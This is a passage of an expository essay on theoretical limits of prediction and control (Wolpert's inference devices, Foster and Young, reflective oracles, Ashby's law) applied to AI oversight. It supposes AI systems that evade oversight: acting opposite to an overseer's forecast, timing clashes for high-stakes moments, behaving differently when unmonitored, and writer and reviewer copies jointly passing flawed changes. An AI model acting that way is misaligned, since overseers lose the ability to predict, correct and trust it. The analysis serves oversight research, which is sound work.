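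It follows that, in any set of devices that are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer all the others. If two could, they would infer each other. Wolpert, "somewhat tongue in cheek", calls this result and its counterpart for emulation monotheism theorems.

Three devices can still form a ring in which the first infers the second, the second infers the third, and the third infers the first. In Wolpert's example, any two of the devices are distinguishable, but their setups together determine the setup of the third. If all combinations of the three setups are possible, the ring is also impossible.

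### Emulating another device

Weak inference means answering questions about another device's conclusion in whatever setup that device has. *Strong inference* is closer to emulation. To strongly infer Alice, Bob must be able to force her into any setup he chooses and correctly answer either probe of her resulting conclusion.

No two devices can strongly infer each other, even if they aren't distinguishable. Suppose two devices, Alice and Bob, could. Alice then has a setup that forces some setup on Bob and guarantees that their answers differ. Bob has a setup that forces Alice into her setup and guarantees that their answers are the same. If Bob uses his, Alice is forced into hers, so their answers must be both the same and different, which is impossible. The second theorem assumed distinguishability so that two conflicting setups could occur together. That assumption isn't needed here because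 each device can force the other's setup.

Wolpert also considers *copies*, which are devices that can reach the same conclusions in the same setups. Two copies can be distinguishable, and one can weakly infer the other. The second theorem then implies that the other cannot weakly infer the first. Copies can therefore differ in what they can infer, because that depends on how each device's conclusions are related to the rest of the world. This suggests that a code writer and a reviewer running on the same underlying model needn't be equally good at anticipating each other.

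A device can strongly infer a copy of itself only if both have infinitely many setups. To strongly infer Alice, Bob needs two setups for each of hers, one for each probe, so he can't do it if they have the same finite number.

### What if a device may sometimes be wrong?

Wolpert next gives each history a probability and measures how well a device does on average. For each probe, take the setup in which the device does best. Score 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and average over the histories with that setup. Then average over the probes. The result is the device's *covariance accuracy*, written ε. If the device answers a probe correctly with probability p, the average score for that probe is

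p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

so a covariance accuracy of ε corresponds to a proportion (1 + ε)/2 of correct answers. A score of 1 means 100% correct, 0.5 means 75% and 0 means 50%.

The percentages can overstate how well a device predicts a system with many possible values. Suppose a system has ten options and a device answers "no" when asked whether the system will take each one. The device is right 90% of the time across the ten questions, which is a score of 0.8, even though it uses no information about the system. This problem doesn't arise when one device infers another's conclusion, because the conclusion has only two possible values, so a score of 0 corresponds to chance.

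In Proposition 10 of the 2017 paper, Wolpert proves by example that two setup-distinguishable devices can infer each other with accuracies as close to 1 as you like. Each device in the example has two setups. A device set to "match" is right if the two answers are the same, and a device set to "oppose" is right if they differ. The answers are the same when both devices are set to match, and differ in all other cases. Two histories have probability a each, six have probability b each, and the rest have probability zero. The probabilities add up to 1, so a = (1 − 6b)/2.

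Each device's accuracy at inferring the other is a/(a + b). If b = 0.01, then a = 0.47 and the accuracy is 0.47/0.48, or about 0.979. This corresponds to 99% correct answers for both devices. The table shows how often each combination of setups occurs in this case and in the evenly split case discussed next.

| First device | Second device | Answers | Who is right | Wolpert's example, b = 0.01 | Independent, even setups |
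|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Match | Same | Both | 94% | 25% |
| Match | Oppose | Different | Second only | 2% | 25% |
| Oppose | Match | Different | First only | 2% | 25% |
| Oppose | Oppose | Different | Both | 2% | 25% |

The example works because the two devices rarely clash. When the first device is set to match, the second is also set to match in 94 cases out of 96, so the first is right 97.9% of the time. When the first is set to oppose, it is always right, so its average accuracy across the two settings is 99%. Distinguishability requires only that a clash be possible, and one clash is enough for the second theorem to rule out a guarantee. As b gets smaller, clashes become rarer and both accuracies approach 100%.

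The score weights the two probes equally, even though each device is set to oppose only 4% of the time. Of all the answers each device gives, 98% are right.

Much stronger limits return if the devices clash often. Proposition 11 is about two devices with two setups each, where the setups are statistically independent and each is used half the time. The product of their accuracies is then at most 1/4:

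ε₁ε₂ ≤ 1/4.

Both devices can reach 0.5 (75% correct). In the last column of the table, each device always answers one of its probes correctly and is at chance on the other.

Counting clashes gives the same bound. With even, independent setups, the devices clash half the time, and exactly one of them is wrong in each clash, so their percentages of correct answers add up to at most 150. In terms of covariance accuracy, ε₁ + ε₂ ≤ 1, so if both are positive, their product is at most 1/4. This bound on the sum is slightly stronger than Wolpert's bound on the product. If one device is right 90% of the time, the other can be right at most 60% of the time, and if one is always right, the other can do no better than chance.

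This limit is looser when the two devices' setups rarely clash. If the setups are still independent but each device is set to oppose only 1% of the time, both can score 0.99. Wolpert's general formula for uneven setups allows this, giving a maximum product of about 0.98. Having more setups can also loosen the limit. Suppose each device has ten equally likely setups, of which one is "match" and one is "oppose". A device set to match then meets one set to oppose only a tenth of the time, and both devices can score 0.9, or 95% correct. This follows from Wolpert's definition but isn't a result in the paper. An AI model has a vast number of possible prompts, so an overseer can learn very little from the limit of 1/4 unless the two sides' questions clash often.

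In matching pennies they clash in every round, so the two players' success rates add up to only 100%.

If Bob strongly infers Alice and Alice infers the weather perfectly, then Bob can infer the weather perfectly by emulating her. Proposition 9 shows that this can fail completely if Alice is only nearly perfect. In Wolpert's example, one device can be 99% correct about some quantity while the device that emulates it does no better than chance. The emulation uses setups that together occur in only 2% of histories, and in those histories the original device does no better than chance either. An overseer who can reproduce a good forecaster's answers in some conditions should therefore check how accurate the forecaster is in those conditions.

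### Does the definition count lucky guesses?

One objection to the theory, which Wolpert himself raises, is that its definition of inference is too generous. A device counts as answering a probe if any of its setups guarantees the right answer, even if an observer would say that the setup was for answering a different question. A scientist who misreads an instrument also counts as answering correctly if a fault in the instrument cancels out the mistake. Setup 2 in the three-history example is another such case, because the device always answers "no" and that happens to be correct.

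The impossibility theorems are stronger because Wolpert's definition of inference counts lucky answers. If two devices can't infer each other even when lucky answers count, they can't do it when only real knowledge counts. Both demon theorems also hold for *physical knowledge*, Wolpert's stricter notion, which requires the device to be able to answer both "yes" and "no" in the circumstances in question. For two distinguishable devices, at least one never has physical knowledge of the other's conclusion. This is a weaker limit than "never" suggests, because a device has physical knowledge only if it can weakly infer the quantity across all histories, so one that is right 99% of the time doesn't qualify.

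The objection weakens the positive results more. Proposition 10 shows that two devices' answers can be related in a way that makes both nearly always right, but it doesn't show that anyone could build two predictors that achieve this by gathering evidence and reasoning about it. The same goes for the claim that one of two copies can infer the other.

In another respect, the definition is demanding. If two devices give the same answer in every history, anyone who knows this can read one answer off the other. Yet neither device infers the other, because neither has a setup in which it correctly answers "is the other one saying no?" Wolpert intends this. He rejects *mutual information*, a standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, because a device that is always wrong would get a perfect score. That is reasonable if the device's answer has to be usable as it stands. But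 an engineer who learns that a monitor is always wrong can reverse its verdicts, and the engineer and monitor together then form a different and much better device.

Wolpert thought that earlier arguments against perfect prediction were too informal. The neuroscientist Donald MacKay claimed in 1960 that a prediction of someone's future can't account for how learning it would affect them. Wolpert replied that engineers routinely account for this kind of effect. For example, they use Bellman's equations to choose an action now based partly on the actions that will follow from it. He also said that the philosopher Karl Popper's idea of "structurally identical predictors" has no formal meaning.

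The reply to MacKay is right only when some forecast would still come true after people had heard it. In that case, a forecast can allow for its own effects. No forecast about Dorst's box meets that condition, and control theory can't supply one that does. Wolpert's first theorem is about a question of this kind.

### What follows for an overseer?

Neither of Wolpert's papers discusses the oversight of AI. A brief search found no later paper by him on inference devices and nobody who applies these theorems to oversight, though such work may exist. The applications to oversight below are therefore inferences. Marshall (2018), in the Santa Fe Institute news item *New proof reveals fundamental limits of scientific knowledge*, hints at the idea by describing the result as a humbling message for "would-be super intelligences". Scientific American emphasised that the result holds however much computing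 power a device has.

The second theorem rules out two distinguishable devices both inferring each other. It leaves open which of them can infer the other, if either can. The theorem does not depend on capability, so the overseer could be the one that succeeds, even against an equally capable system or one with far more computing power.

The theorem also concerns only the system's conclusion about the overseer, while most overseers want to know something else, such as whether the system will delete a file. Suppose the overseer is always right about deletions and the system is always right about what the overseer has concluded, so the system knows what the overseer expects and does it anyway. The second theorem allows this combination even when the two are distinguishable.

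The theorem becomes a problem for the overseer when the system's action depends on what the system concludes about the overseer. A contrapredictive system might delete the file exactly when it concludes that the overseer expects no deletion. Predicting the action is then the same task as predicting that conclusion, and the overseer and the system can't both be guaranteed to be right. So whether the theorem applies depends on both whether the system has knowledge of the overseer and how it uses that knowledge.

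Overseers can also partly control whether the two sides are distinguishable. An overseer who writes the system's prompt at least partly sets up both sides. In the extreme case, a single switch sets up two devices so that their answers always match in one position and always differ in the other. Each device then infers the other perfectly, without violating any theorem. Real systems also receive input that the overseer doesn't choose, such as web pages and user messages, and to that extent the setups can vary separately.

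If the two sides are distinguishable and the system does react to what it infers, the overseer still loses only the guarantee of a correct prediction. Proposition 10 allows an overseer to be right 99% of the time about a system that is right 99% of the time about the overseer. It is more useful to ask how often the overseer's questions clash with the system's than whether mutual prediction is possible. An adversarial system would try to make them clash whenever the stakes were high. The overseer could then average 99% accuracy and still fail in the 1% of cases that matter most, as in the matching pennies game with unequal stakes.

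The same limits apply to control. In the 2007 paper, a device *controls* a quantity if it can make any answer to any probe of that quantity true and also correctly conclude what the answer is. Control in this sense implies inference, so no two distinguishable devices can control each other. Wolpert contrasts this with *semi-control*, the ability to force each value without necessarily knowing what it is. Someone who can reliably switch a system on or off semi-controls whether it runs, without having to predict the system.

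One of Wolpert's results is about checking answers instead of predicting them. For any checker, there is some other device whose answers it can't correctly assess. That device answers a question whose true answer is always "no" by copying the checker's yes-or-no verdict on its answer. If the verdict is "yes, that's correct", the device has answered "yes" and is wrong. If the verdict is "no, that's incorrect", the device has answered "no" and is right. As with the first theorem, a device that defeats one checker needn't defeat another. The construction also requires the device's answer to match the verdict on that same answer. A system that has to commit to its work before the overseer examines it would have to predict the verdict, which is harder if the overseer varies its checks at random.

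The closest AI counterpart to Wolpert's first theorem is in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026). The paper uses the diagonal argument about programs that run their own predictors to show that any algorithm that always declares an AI agent safe or unsafe misjudges some agent. That agent runs the algorithm on itself, then makes a harmless request if the verdict is "unsafe" and a dangerous one if the verdict is "safe". Unlike Wolpert's theorems, this argument requires an agent that can run the algorithm.

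The proof in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* rules out an algorithm that gives every agent the correct verdict. An overseer can still accept only agents that it can show to be safe, for instance because they have no access to dangerous tools, and reject all the others. Some of the rejected agents will be safe, but the overseer may find that acceptable. The paper is therefore too quick to dismiss testing a limited collection of agents as essentially the same problem, on the grounds that one would have to identify the agents on which the algorithm works.

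Other AI research also starts, as Wolpert does, from the premise that a predictor is part of the world it predicts. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the obstacles to defining good reasoning for an agent whose model of the world must fit inside that world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) presents a theory of learning among several AI agents, in which the agents predict each other consistently. The theory assumes that they all consult the same oracle, an idealised source of answers that no real computer could provide. The agents also assign probabilities to each other's actions, which is a weaker requirement than the guaranteed "yes" or "no" in Wolpert's theorems.

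## Can two equal reasoners hold accurate beliefs about each other?

If two reasoners need only the probabilities of each other's moves, rather than the guaranteed answers in Wolpert's theorems, some results show that accurate beliefs are possible and others show that they are impossible. Which results apply depends on quite fine details of the assumptions.

The positive results began in economics. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) showed that a published forecast can be accurate even when people react to it. Herbert Simon published a similar argument about election polls the same year. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern had argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people's reactions can make a published forecast false.

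### Forecasts that come true once published

Let P be the published forecast of some quantity, and let R(P) be the quantity's value after people react to the forecast. The forecast is correct if R(P) = P, that is, if P is a *fixed point* of R.

Suppose drivers can cross a river by a bridge or a tunnel, and the traffic office publishes a forecast of the share who will take the bridge. Drivers dislike crowds, so a higher forecast sends more of them to the tunnel:

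R(P) = 0.9 − 0.5P.

If the office forecasts that 80% of drivers will take the bridge, only 50% do. If it forecasts 50%, then 65% do. But if it forecasts 60%, then 60% do, so the forecast is correct even though everyone has read it and reacted.

If people react continuously, such a point always exists. On a graph of R(P) against P, with both running from 0 to 1, the curve starts on or above the diagonal R(P) = P and ends on or below it. Because the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to forecasts that cover several quantities at once.

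The proof doesn't locate the fixed point. In the example, the office could find it by publishing each day's result as the next day's forecast, which gives 80%, 50%, 65%, 57.5% and so on towards 60%. If drivers reacted three times as strongly, the fixed point could still be 60%, but the same method starting from 50% would give 75%, 37.5% and about 94%, and would eventually alternate between 100% and 0%.

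Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the forecaster in the 1954 argument has to know all of R, including how far people believe the forecast. A correct forecast may therefore exist that nobody can find. The requirement is weaker in Palacio-Vera's own model, where people revise their expectations after each mistake. If enough of them do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as the drivers do, a correct public forecast is possible even when the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe it. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy trading under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

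A contrapredictive system choosing between the red and green lights does not react continuously. Its graph is two dots, neither on the diagonal. If the forecast can be a probability P of green, and the system turns on green with probability 1 − P, the dots become the ends of a straight line that crosses the diagonal at ½. The forecast and the system's choice must both be probabilistic. If the system instead turns on green whenever P is below ½, and red otherwise, its graph jumps across the diagonal at ½ and there is no fixed point.

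Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* gets around jumps by randomising the forecast. Against the system just described, a forecaster can toss a coin each time and announce either a 49% or a 51% chance of green. The system turns on green after every 49% and red after every 51%. Green comes on half the time and the average forecast is 50%, so the forecasts show almost no error under any check that treats 49% and 51% as nearly the same, but large errors under a check that separates them. Perdomo's algorithms do something similar for far more complicated reactions, and in many cases need about as much data and computing as ordinary machine learning. Perdomo also proves that forecasts can pass every continuous check of the first kind and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

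AI forecasters may also miss a fixed point because of how they are scored in training. Developers can train a model to forecast with a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the best average score for honest probabilities as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* examines the case where it does, in which the model can also improve its score by making the outcome easier to predict. Suppose the traffic office's penalty is the squared error of its forecast for one randomly chosen driver. Announcing 60% gives an average penalty of 0.24. Announcing 57.5% sends 61.25% of drivers to the bridge and gives a penalty of about 0.239, so the rule rewards a forecast that is almost four points too low. Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* describes a training method that does lead to fixed points, because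 it ignores the forecast's influence on the outcome.

### Learning to predict by playing

The traffic office forecasts drivers who don't forecast it. When two equal reasoners face each other, each forecasts the other and has to learn from the other's moves.

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows their own payoffs and starts with a *prior*, which assigns probabilities to the strategies the other might be using. A strategy is a complete rule for what to do after any history of play. The players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule as they watch each other's moves, and always choose what maximises their own expected payoff, with later rounds counting for less.

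A prior contains a *grain of truth* if it gives any positive probability to the strategy the other player is using. If both players' priors do, both eventually predict the course of play accurately, and their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

Even a tiny probability is enough. Suppose A gives a probability of 1/1,000 to B's real strategy, which is a fixed sequence of heads and tails. A's overall probability for that sequence is then at least 1/1,000, however long it runs. Each time A gives B's actual next move only a 50% chance, A's overall probability for the sequence so far halves. Ten halvings would bring it down to 1/1,024, which is below 1/1,000, so A can make this mistake at most nine times, even in an endless game. A similar limit holds on average if B randomises.

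The players learn only about situations that come up, so if B would act quite differently after a history that never occurs, A may never find out. This suggests that an overseer who always monitors a system could learn to predict it perfectly under monitoring while learning nothing about what it would do without monitoring.

Choosing a prior is the hard part. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example that works. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate up to some round *t* (which may never come) or until someone defects, and will then defect forever. The best reply is to cooperate until the other seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect forever. This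 reply is one of the strategies that the other player considers possible, so both priors contain a grain of truth. The players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

The grain of truth is lost if we add tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, because the best reply to the larger set is no longer in it. According to Leike and colleagues, this is typical because a Bayesian player usually needs to be more powerful than whatever it is predicting, and two players can't each be more powerful than the other.

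The economist John Nachbar showed from 1997 onwards how general the difficulty is. Foster and Young, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), illustrate it with matching pennies. Each player believes the other is tossing a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. Suppose A, who wins if the pennies match, has shown heads six times in ten rounds. If B began by thinking every bias equally likely, B now puts the chance of another heads at 7/12, or 58%, so B's best reply is to play tails for certain. But A thinks B is tossing a coin, and so gives a middling probability to a move that is already settled. Both players are rational given their beliefs, but neither behaves in a way the other considers possible.

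Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, restate Nachbar's theorem as four conditions on a set of strategies. In a class of games that includes matching pennies, no set can meet all four:

- Players who start with beliefs about the set learn to predict each other.
- The set still contains every strategy after simple changes, such as swapping the names of the actions.
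- For every randomising strategy in the set, there is also a non-random one that only ever takes actions to which the randomising strategy gives more than some minimum probability. (Wyeth and colleagues call this condition *purity*.)
- Each player always has a nearly best reply within the set.

### Foster and Young's theorem

Nachbar's theorem leaves room for hope that some cleverer prior, or some method of learning that isn't Bayesian, would do better. Foster and Young closed off that hope for a certain class of games. Their theorem covers every prior and every learning rule, and it assumes the following:

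- Two players repeat a game in which one's gain is very nearly the other's loss, and in which any equilibrium requires both to use all of their actions some of the time.
- Before the first round, chance adds a small amount to each payoff, drawn from a continuous range. Both players know the range, but only the owner of a payoff knows its exact value.
- Both players are strictly rational. At every point they choose whatever maximises their expected payoff given their forecasts, even if the advantage is minute.
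- They forecast only from the actions they have seen.

If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium. Foster and Young count a player as learning to predict if the player's forecast probabilities approach the probabilities with which the other player intends to act. The player doesn't have to guess each random action correctly, and can still make bad forecasts if these become rare enough.

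Their example is matching pennies with snacks as prizes. If both players show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. If A shows heads and B tails, A buys B a Coke. If A shows tails and B heads, A buys B a bag of chips. They play once a day, their tastes never change, and neither knows how much the other likes each prize. Suppose at first that they care only about the current day.

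1. After ten days B seems to have been alternating, and tails is next. A predicts tails and therefore plays tails for certain.
2. If B is a good predictor, B expects A to play tails and so plays heads. A's prediction was wrong.
3. The same thing happens with any other pair of forecasts that leads both players to a definite move. One of them always wants to match and the other to mismatch, so they can't both have foreseen what happened. If both are to predict well, at least one must intend to randomise.
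4. Suppose it is B. A strictly rational player randomises only if both moves are worth exactly the same. Say that B gives A a 12.7% chance of playing heads. Writing u for the value B places on each outcome, B is indifferent only if

   0.127 u(buy cone) + 0.873 u(eat chips) = 0.127 u(drink coke) + 0.873 u(buy shake).

5. There is no reason why B's tastes should satisfy this equation. The difference to B between eating chips and buying a shake would have to be about 0.1455 times the difference between drinking a coke and buying a cone, to infinitely many decimal places.
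6. B could have made a different forecast, but not just any forecast. It depends on B's initial beliefs and on what has happened so far, and there are only 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible ten-day histories. Nor can B adjust the forecast to suit B's own tastes, because A doesn't know those tastes and can't be reacting to them. That leaves at most a million equations on day eleven, and a finite number on every other day.
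7. The chance that a value from a continuous range satisfies any of these equations exactly is zero. So neither player ever randomises, and every day at least one of them makes a bad forecast.

Jordan had used the argument about indifference in 1993, also for players who ignore the future. Foster and Young's main technical advance was extending it to patient players, who might threaten or reward each other over many rounds. They show that if both players predicted well, neither could expect to gain much from the other, because the game is almost zero-sum and each can nearly break even by tossing a fair coin. Both would then have to randomise for many rounds in a row, which again requires an exact equality between payoffs that has probability zero.

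The theorem isn't about AI, so what follows about overseers is inference. The proof depends heavily on strict rationality. If a reasoner is willing to toss a coin between two options of nearly equal value, the equation in step 4 doesn't have to hold exactly, and the proof no longer applies. Nobody has shown that language models, whose output is partly random, maximise anything that precisely. An overseer may also have more to go on than past actions, such as access to the system's internals or a copy to experiment on, and the theorem doesn't cover those cases.

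Foster and Young add that the difficulty is in the players predicting each other, and that an outside observer may still see regularities in their play. In *fictitious play*, for example, each player assumes that the other will make each move as often as in the past, and chooses the best reply. In games like matching pennies, the long-run frequencies of the moves then approach the equilibrium ones. An observer reading the records could report that both players show heads about half the time, even though neither chose at random or learned to predict the other.

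### Programs that can ask about themselves

If A tries to predict B by running B's program, and B's program works by running A's, neither ever finishes. In 2015 Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proposed an idealised device, called a *reflective oracle*, that stops this regress. It answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?" The program may toss coins and consult the oracle.

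The oracle must answer "yes" if the true probability is above p and "no" if it is below. If the two are equal, it may answer at random. It also has some leeway with programs that might never finish. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever, the oracle must answer "yes" for any p below 0.3 and "no" for any p above 0.5, and it may give either answer for any p in between.

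Such a device can exist despite an apparent diagonal argument against it, because it may answer some questions at random. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, and then does the opposite. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers "yes", so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is 1, the program never outputs 1, and the answer should have been "no". If q is 0, the program always outputs 1, and the answer should have been "yes". If q is ½, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, the only case where the oracle may answer at random. So the oracle must answer "yes" or "no" with equal probability. The proof that an oracle can satisfy all such conditions at once uses a more general version of the fixed-point theorem behind the 1954 results.

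Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to build a set of strategies that contains its own best replies. The set consists of every strategy that a program can carry out with coin tosses and access to one particular oracle, so it includes all ordinary computable strategies. Suppose a player in this set has to choose between heads and tails, and the expected payoffs, on a scale from 0 to 1, are V(heads) and V(tails). The player writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

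(V(heads) − V(tails) + 1) / 2

and asks the oracle whether this is greater than ½. If heads is worth 0.7 and tails 0.6, the probability is 0.55, the answer is "yes", and the player chooses heads. If tails is worth more, the answer is "no". If they are worth exactly the same, the oracle may answer at random, and it doesn't matter which move the player makes. The whole procedure is a program with access to the oracle, so the best reply belongs to the set.

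The oracle's random answers also supply the mixed strategies. A Bayesian player never gains by randomising, which is why the coin-bias beliefs in Nachbar's example failed. Here, players who are indifferent between actions let the oracle choose, and it does so with probabilities that keep everyone's beliefs consistent.

The set also contains a strategy that can serve as a prior giving some weight to every member of the set. Players who start with this prior have a grain of truth about each other, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. The 2016 paper hadn't correctly stated or proved this part of the argument, and Wyeth and colleagues, including two of the 2016 authors, later completed it. In a repeated game whose rules they know, the players eventually play almost exactly as they would in some *approximate* Nash equilibrium, where nobody could gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategies.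 This holds for any ε above zero.

Players can still settle on poor strategies if they don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues describe two players who are unknowingly playing matching pennies. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the mismatcher always plays heads. Either could win every round by changing strategy. But each starts with a strong belief that any departure from its routine would bring a payoff of zero forever, so neither tries one. *Thompson sampling* avoids this problem. A player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. In any computable game, players who do this explore enough that the probability of each making a nearly best reply approaches 100%.

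### Which assumptions give way?

Nachbar's and Foster and Young's theorems are still correct. The new set of strategies escapes each of them by failing one of its conditions.

Nachbar's theorem assumes purity, which means that for every strategy in the set, some non-random strategy in the set takes only actions that the first might take. The set of programs that can consult the oracle doesn't meet this condition. If the programs are numbered, one strategy in the set asks the oracle in each round *t* what program *t* would do, then does the opposite. If program *t* is non-random, this strategy is certain to differ from it in round *t*. So no non-random strategy in the set takes only actions that this strategy might take.

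Foster and Young's theorem assumes that payoffs are drawn from a continuous range, while the 2016 and 2024 results require payoffs that a program can compute. There are only as many computable payoffs as there are programs, so a draw from a continuous range has zero probability of landing on one. Foster and Young's "almost all" therefore excludes every case in which the oracle's players succeed.

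Rounding payoffs to ten decimal places, as a real computer might, still leaves an ordinary learner very unlikely to be exactly indifferent, so finite precision alone doesn't establish the positive result. Wyeth and colleagues give a further reason why the impossibility argument fails in their setting. The players' beliefs include programs that may never finish, and the oracle determines how these are counted. It can therefore adjust the probabilities enough to make heads and tails exactly equal in value. An ordinary learner has nothing that adjusts its forecasts in this way.

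### Could a real machine do this?

No program can compute a reflective oracle's answers exactly, but Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracle is *limit-computable*. This means a program can produce a series of provisional answers that get as close as you like to the right one, though there is no general way to tell how close they are at any moment.

Whether a program ever stops is limit-computable in the same sense. A procedure can answer "it runs forever" while the program is running, and change the answer to "it stops" if the program stops. The answer is always right eventually, but someone who has seen "it runs forever" for a year doesn't know whether that answer is final.

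The program for the oracle works through a list of all possible questions. At stage *k* it looks for answers to the first *k* questions, rounded to multiples of 1/2ᵏ, that are consistent with what the programs do in their first *k* steps. If it reaches a dead end, it goes back and revises earlier answers, but it revises each answer only finitely many times. An overseer running this procedure could stop at any time and use the current answers, but could not give a margin of error for them. Leike and colleagues describe their solution as purely theoretical, but suggest it might lead to practical methods.

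A more serious limitation may be that all the players have to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and hard to justify. They point out that people have limited computing power too, so any chain of "I think that you think" has to stop somewhere, and a reflective oracle is one possible model of where it stops. Players with a shared oracle have no default answer for a predictor to exploit, unlike the programs in the contest with a deadline. But two separately built systems would have no reason to share an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues think that members of a common culture, or parts of a single mind, might come closer to sharing one.

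Two copies of one AI model might come closer as well, though sharing weights is not the same as sharing an oracle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explores what happens when players take such similarities into account. Its agents predict their own actions along with everyone else's, so an agent's own choice becomes evidence about what a similar agent will do. In a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies, each expects the other to make the same choice, and both cooperate, whereas the only Nash equilibrium of a single round is for both to defect. This is good news for mutual prediction. For oversight it could be bad news, since a reviewer and a writer that are copies might by the same reasoning both choose to let a flawed change through. (The paper doesn't discuss this case.)

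### What would the overseer know?

If an overseer and an equally capable system met all of these conditions, the usefulness of the overseer's beliefs would depend on the game. Two players who have settled into cooperating in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can each predict the other's next move and expect to be right nearly every time.

In matching pennies, players who care mainly about the current round would eventually play heads and tails about equally often, and each would know this about the other. No learning rule or extra computing power could improve on those fifty-fifty probabilities, so even an overseer with accurate beliefs could predict the next move no better than chance.

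With the unequal stakes described earlier, where heads stands for a rare and harmful action, the overseer would know that the system plays heads one time in five. The overseer could then expect about 20 harmful actions in every hundred and use that rate to decide how many actions to inspect, but not which ones.

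## How many different responses does an overseer need?

An overseer that sees each action before it takes effect doesn't have to predict it, but does need a suitable response to any action the system takes. In 1956 W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, worked out how many different responses this requires, and several recent papers on AI oversight rely on his result.

In Ashby's terms, a *regulator* is anything that acts to keep chosen quantities within acceptable limits, such as a thermostat that keeps a water bath between 36 and 37°C. A *disturbance* is anything that threatens to push those quantities out of range, such as a draught or someone adding cold water. Ashby was writing about machines and living things, but the recent papers treat the overseer as the regulator and AI systems' behaviour as the source of disturbance.

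### Twelve disturbances and three responses

Ashby describes regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes, where each row is a disturbance and each column is a response. The regulator sees which row it has been given and picks a column, and the entry where they cross is the outcome. Ashby assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so if the regulator always makes the same response, every disturbance leads to a different outcome.

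Imagine that something knocks the hand of a clock to one of the 12 hours. The regulator can leave the hand alone, turn it back one hour or turn it back two. These are the first six rows of the table:

| Hand knocked to | Leave it | Back one hour | Back two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | **12** | 11 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | **12** | 11 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | **12** |
| 3 | **3** | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | **3** | 2 |
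| 5 | 5 | 4 | **3** |

The regulator chooses the entries in bold to bring the hand to 12 after any of the first three disturbances and to 3 after any of the next three. It can bring the hand to 6 or 9 after the other six in the same way, so the hand always ends at one of four hours.

No strategy can do better. Each column contains 12 only once, so three columns can bring at most three disturbances to 12, and the same is true of every other hour. Twelve disturbances therefore leave at least four outcomes. With r disturbances (rows) and c responses (columns),

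number of outcomes ≥ r / c.

This is the *law of requisite variety*, where *variety* is Ashby's measure of how many distinct states or responses something has. To hold the hand at a single hour, the regulator would need at least 12 responses.

Ashby usually expressed variety as a logarithm, which turns the division into a subtraction. If V_D, V_R and V_E are the logarithms of the numbers of disturbances, responses and outcomes, then

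V_E ≥ V_D − V_R.

With logarithms to base 2, variety is measured in bits. The clock has about 3.58 bits of disturbance and 1.58 bits of response, which leaves 2 bits, or four outcomes.

Counting treats rare and common disturbances alike. Ashby also proved a version that uses *entropy*, a measure of average uncertainty that takes account of how often each thing happens. Under a matching assumption,

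H(E) ≥ H(D) − [H(R) − H(R|D)].

Here H(R) is the uncertainty about the response, and H(R|D) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the disturbance. The difference measures how much the response depends on the disturbance. If a regulator chooses among the three clock responses by rolling a die, without looking at the hand, the difference is zero and the responses don't reduce the uncertainty.

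Randomising doesn't protect the regulator as it protects a player in matching pennies, because the regulator sees the disturbance before responding. An adversarial system that understood the regulator's strategy could still pick whichever disturbance led to the worst of the four outcomes that the regulator can't eliminate.

The law is a mathematical fact about tables, so no experiment or invention could overturn it. But it applies to an overseer only if the overseer's situation can be described by such a table.

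### Adding a way to halt

We can add a fourth column, "halt", to the clock table. Halting switches the clock off, and we'll assume a stopped clock is acceptable. The entry in all 12 rows of this column is "stopped", so this one response gives the same acceptable outcome whatever the disturbance.

This doesn't contradict the law, because the new column breaks the assumption that no outcome repeats. Ashby extended the law to cover repeats. If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, then

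number of outcomes ≥ r / (k × c).

For a regulator whose only response is to halt, r and k are both 12 and c is 1, so the minimum is one outcome. On a logarithmic scale, the repeats lower the minimum by a further log k.

Many overseers of AI have something like a halt column. They can reject a code change, withdraw a permission or shut a system down. (This is an inference, as Ashby doesn't discuss the case.)

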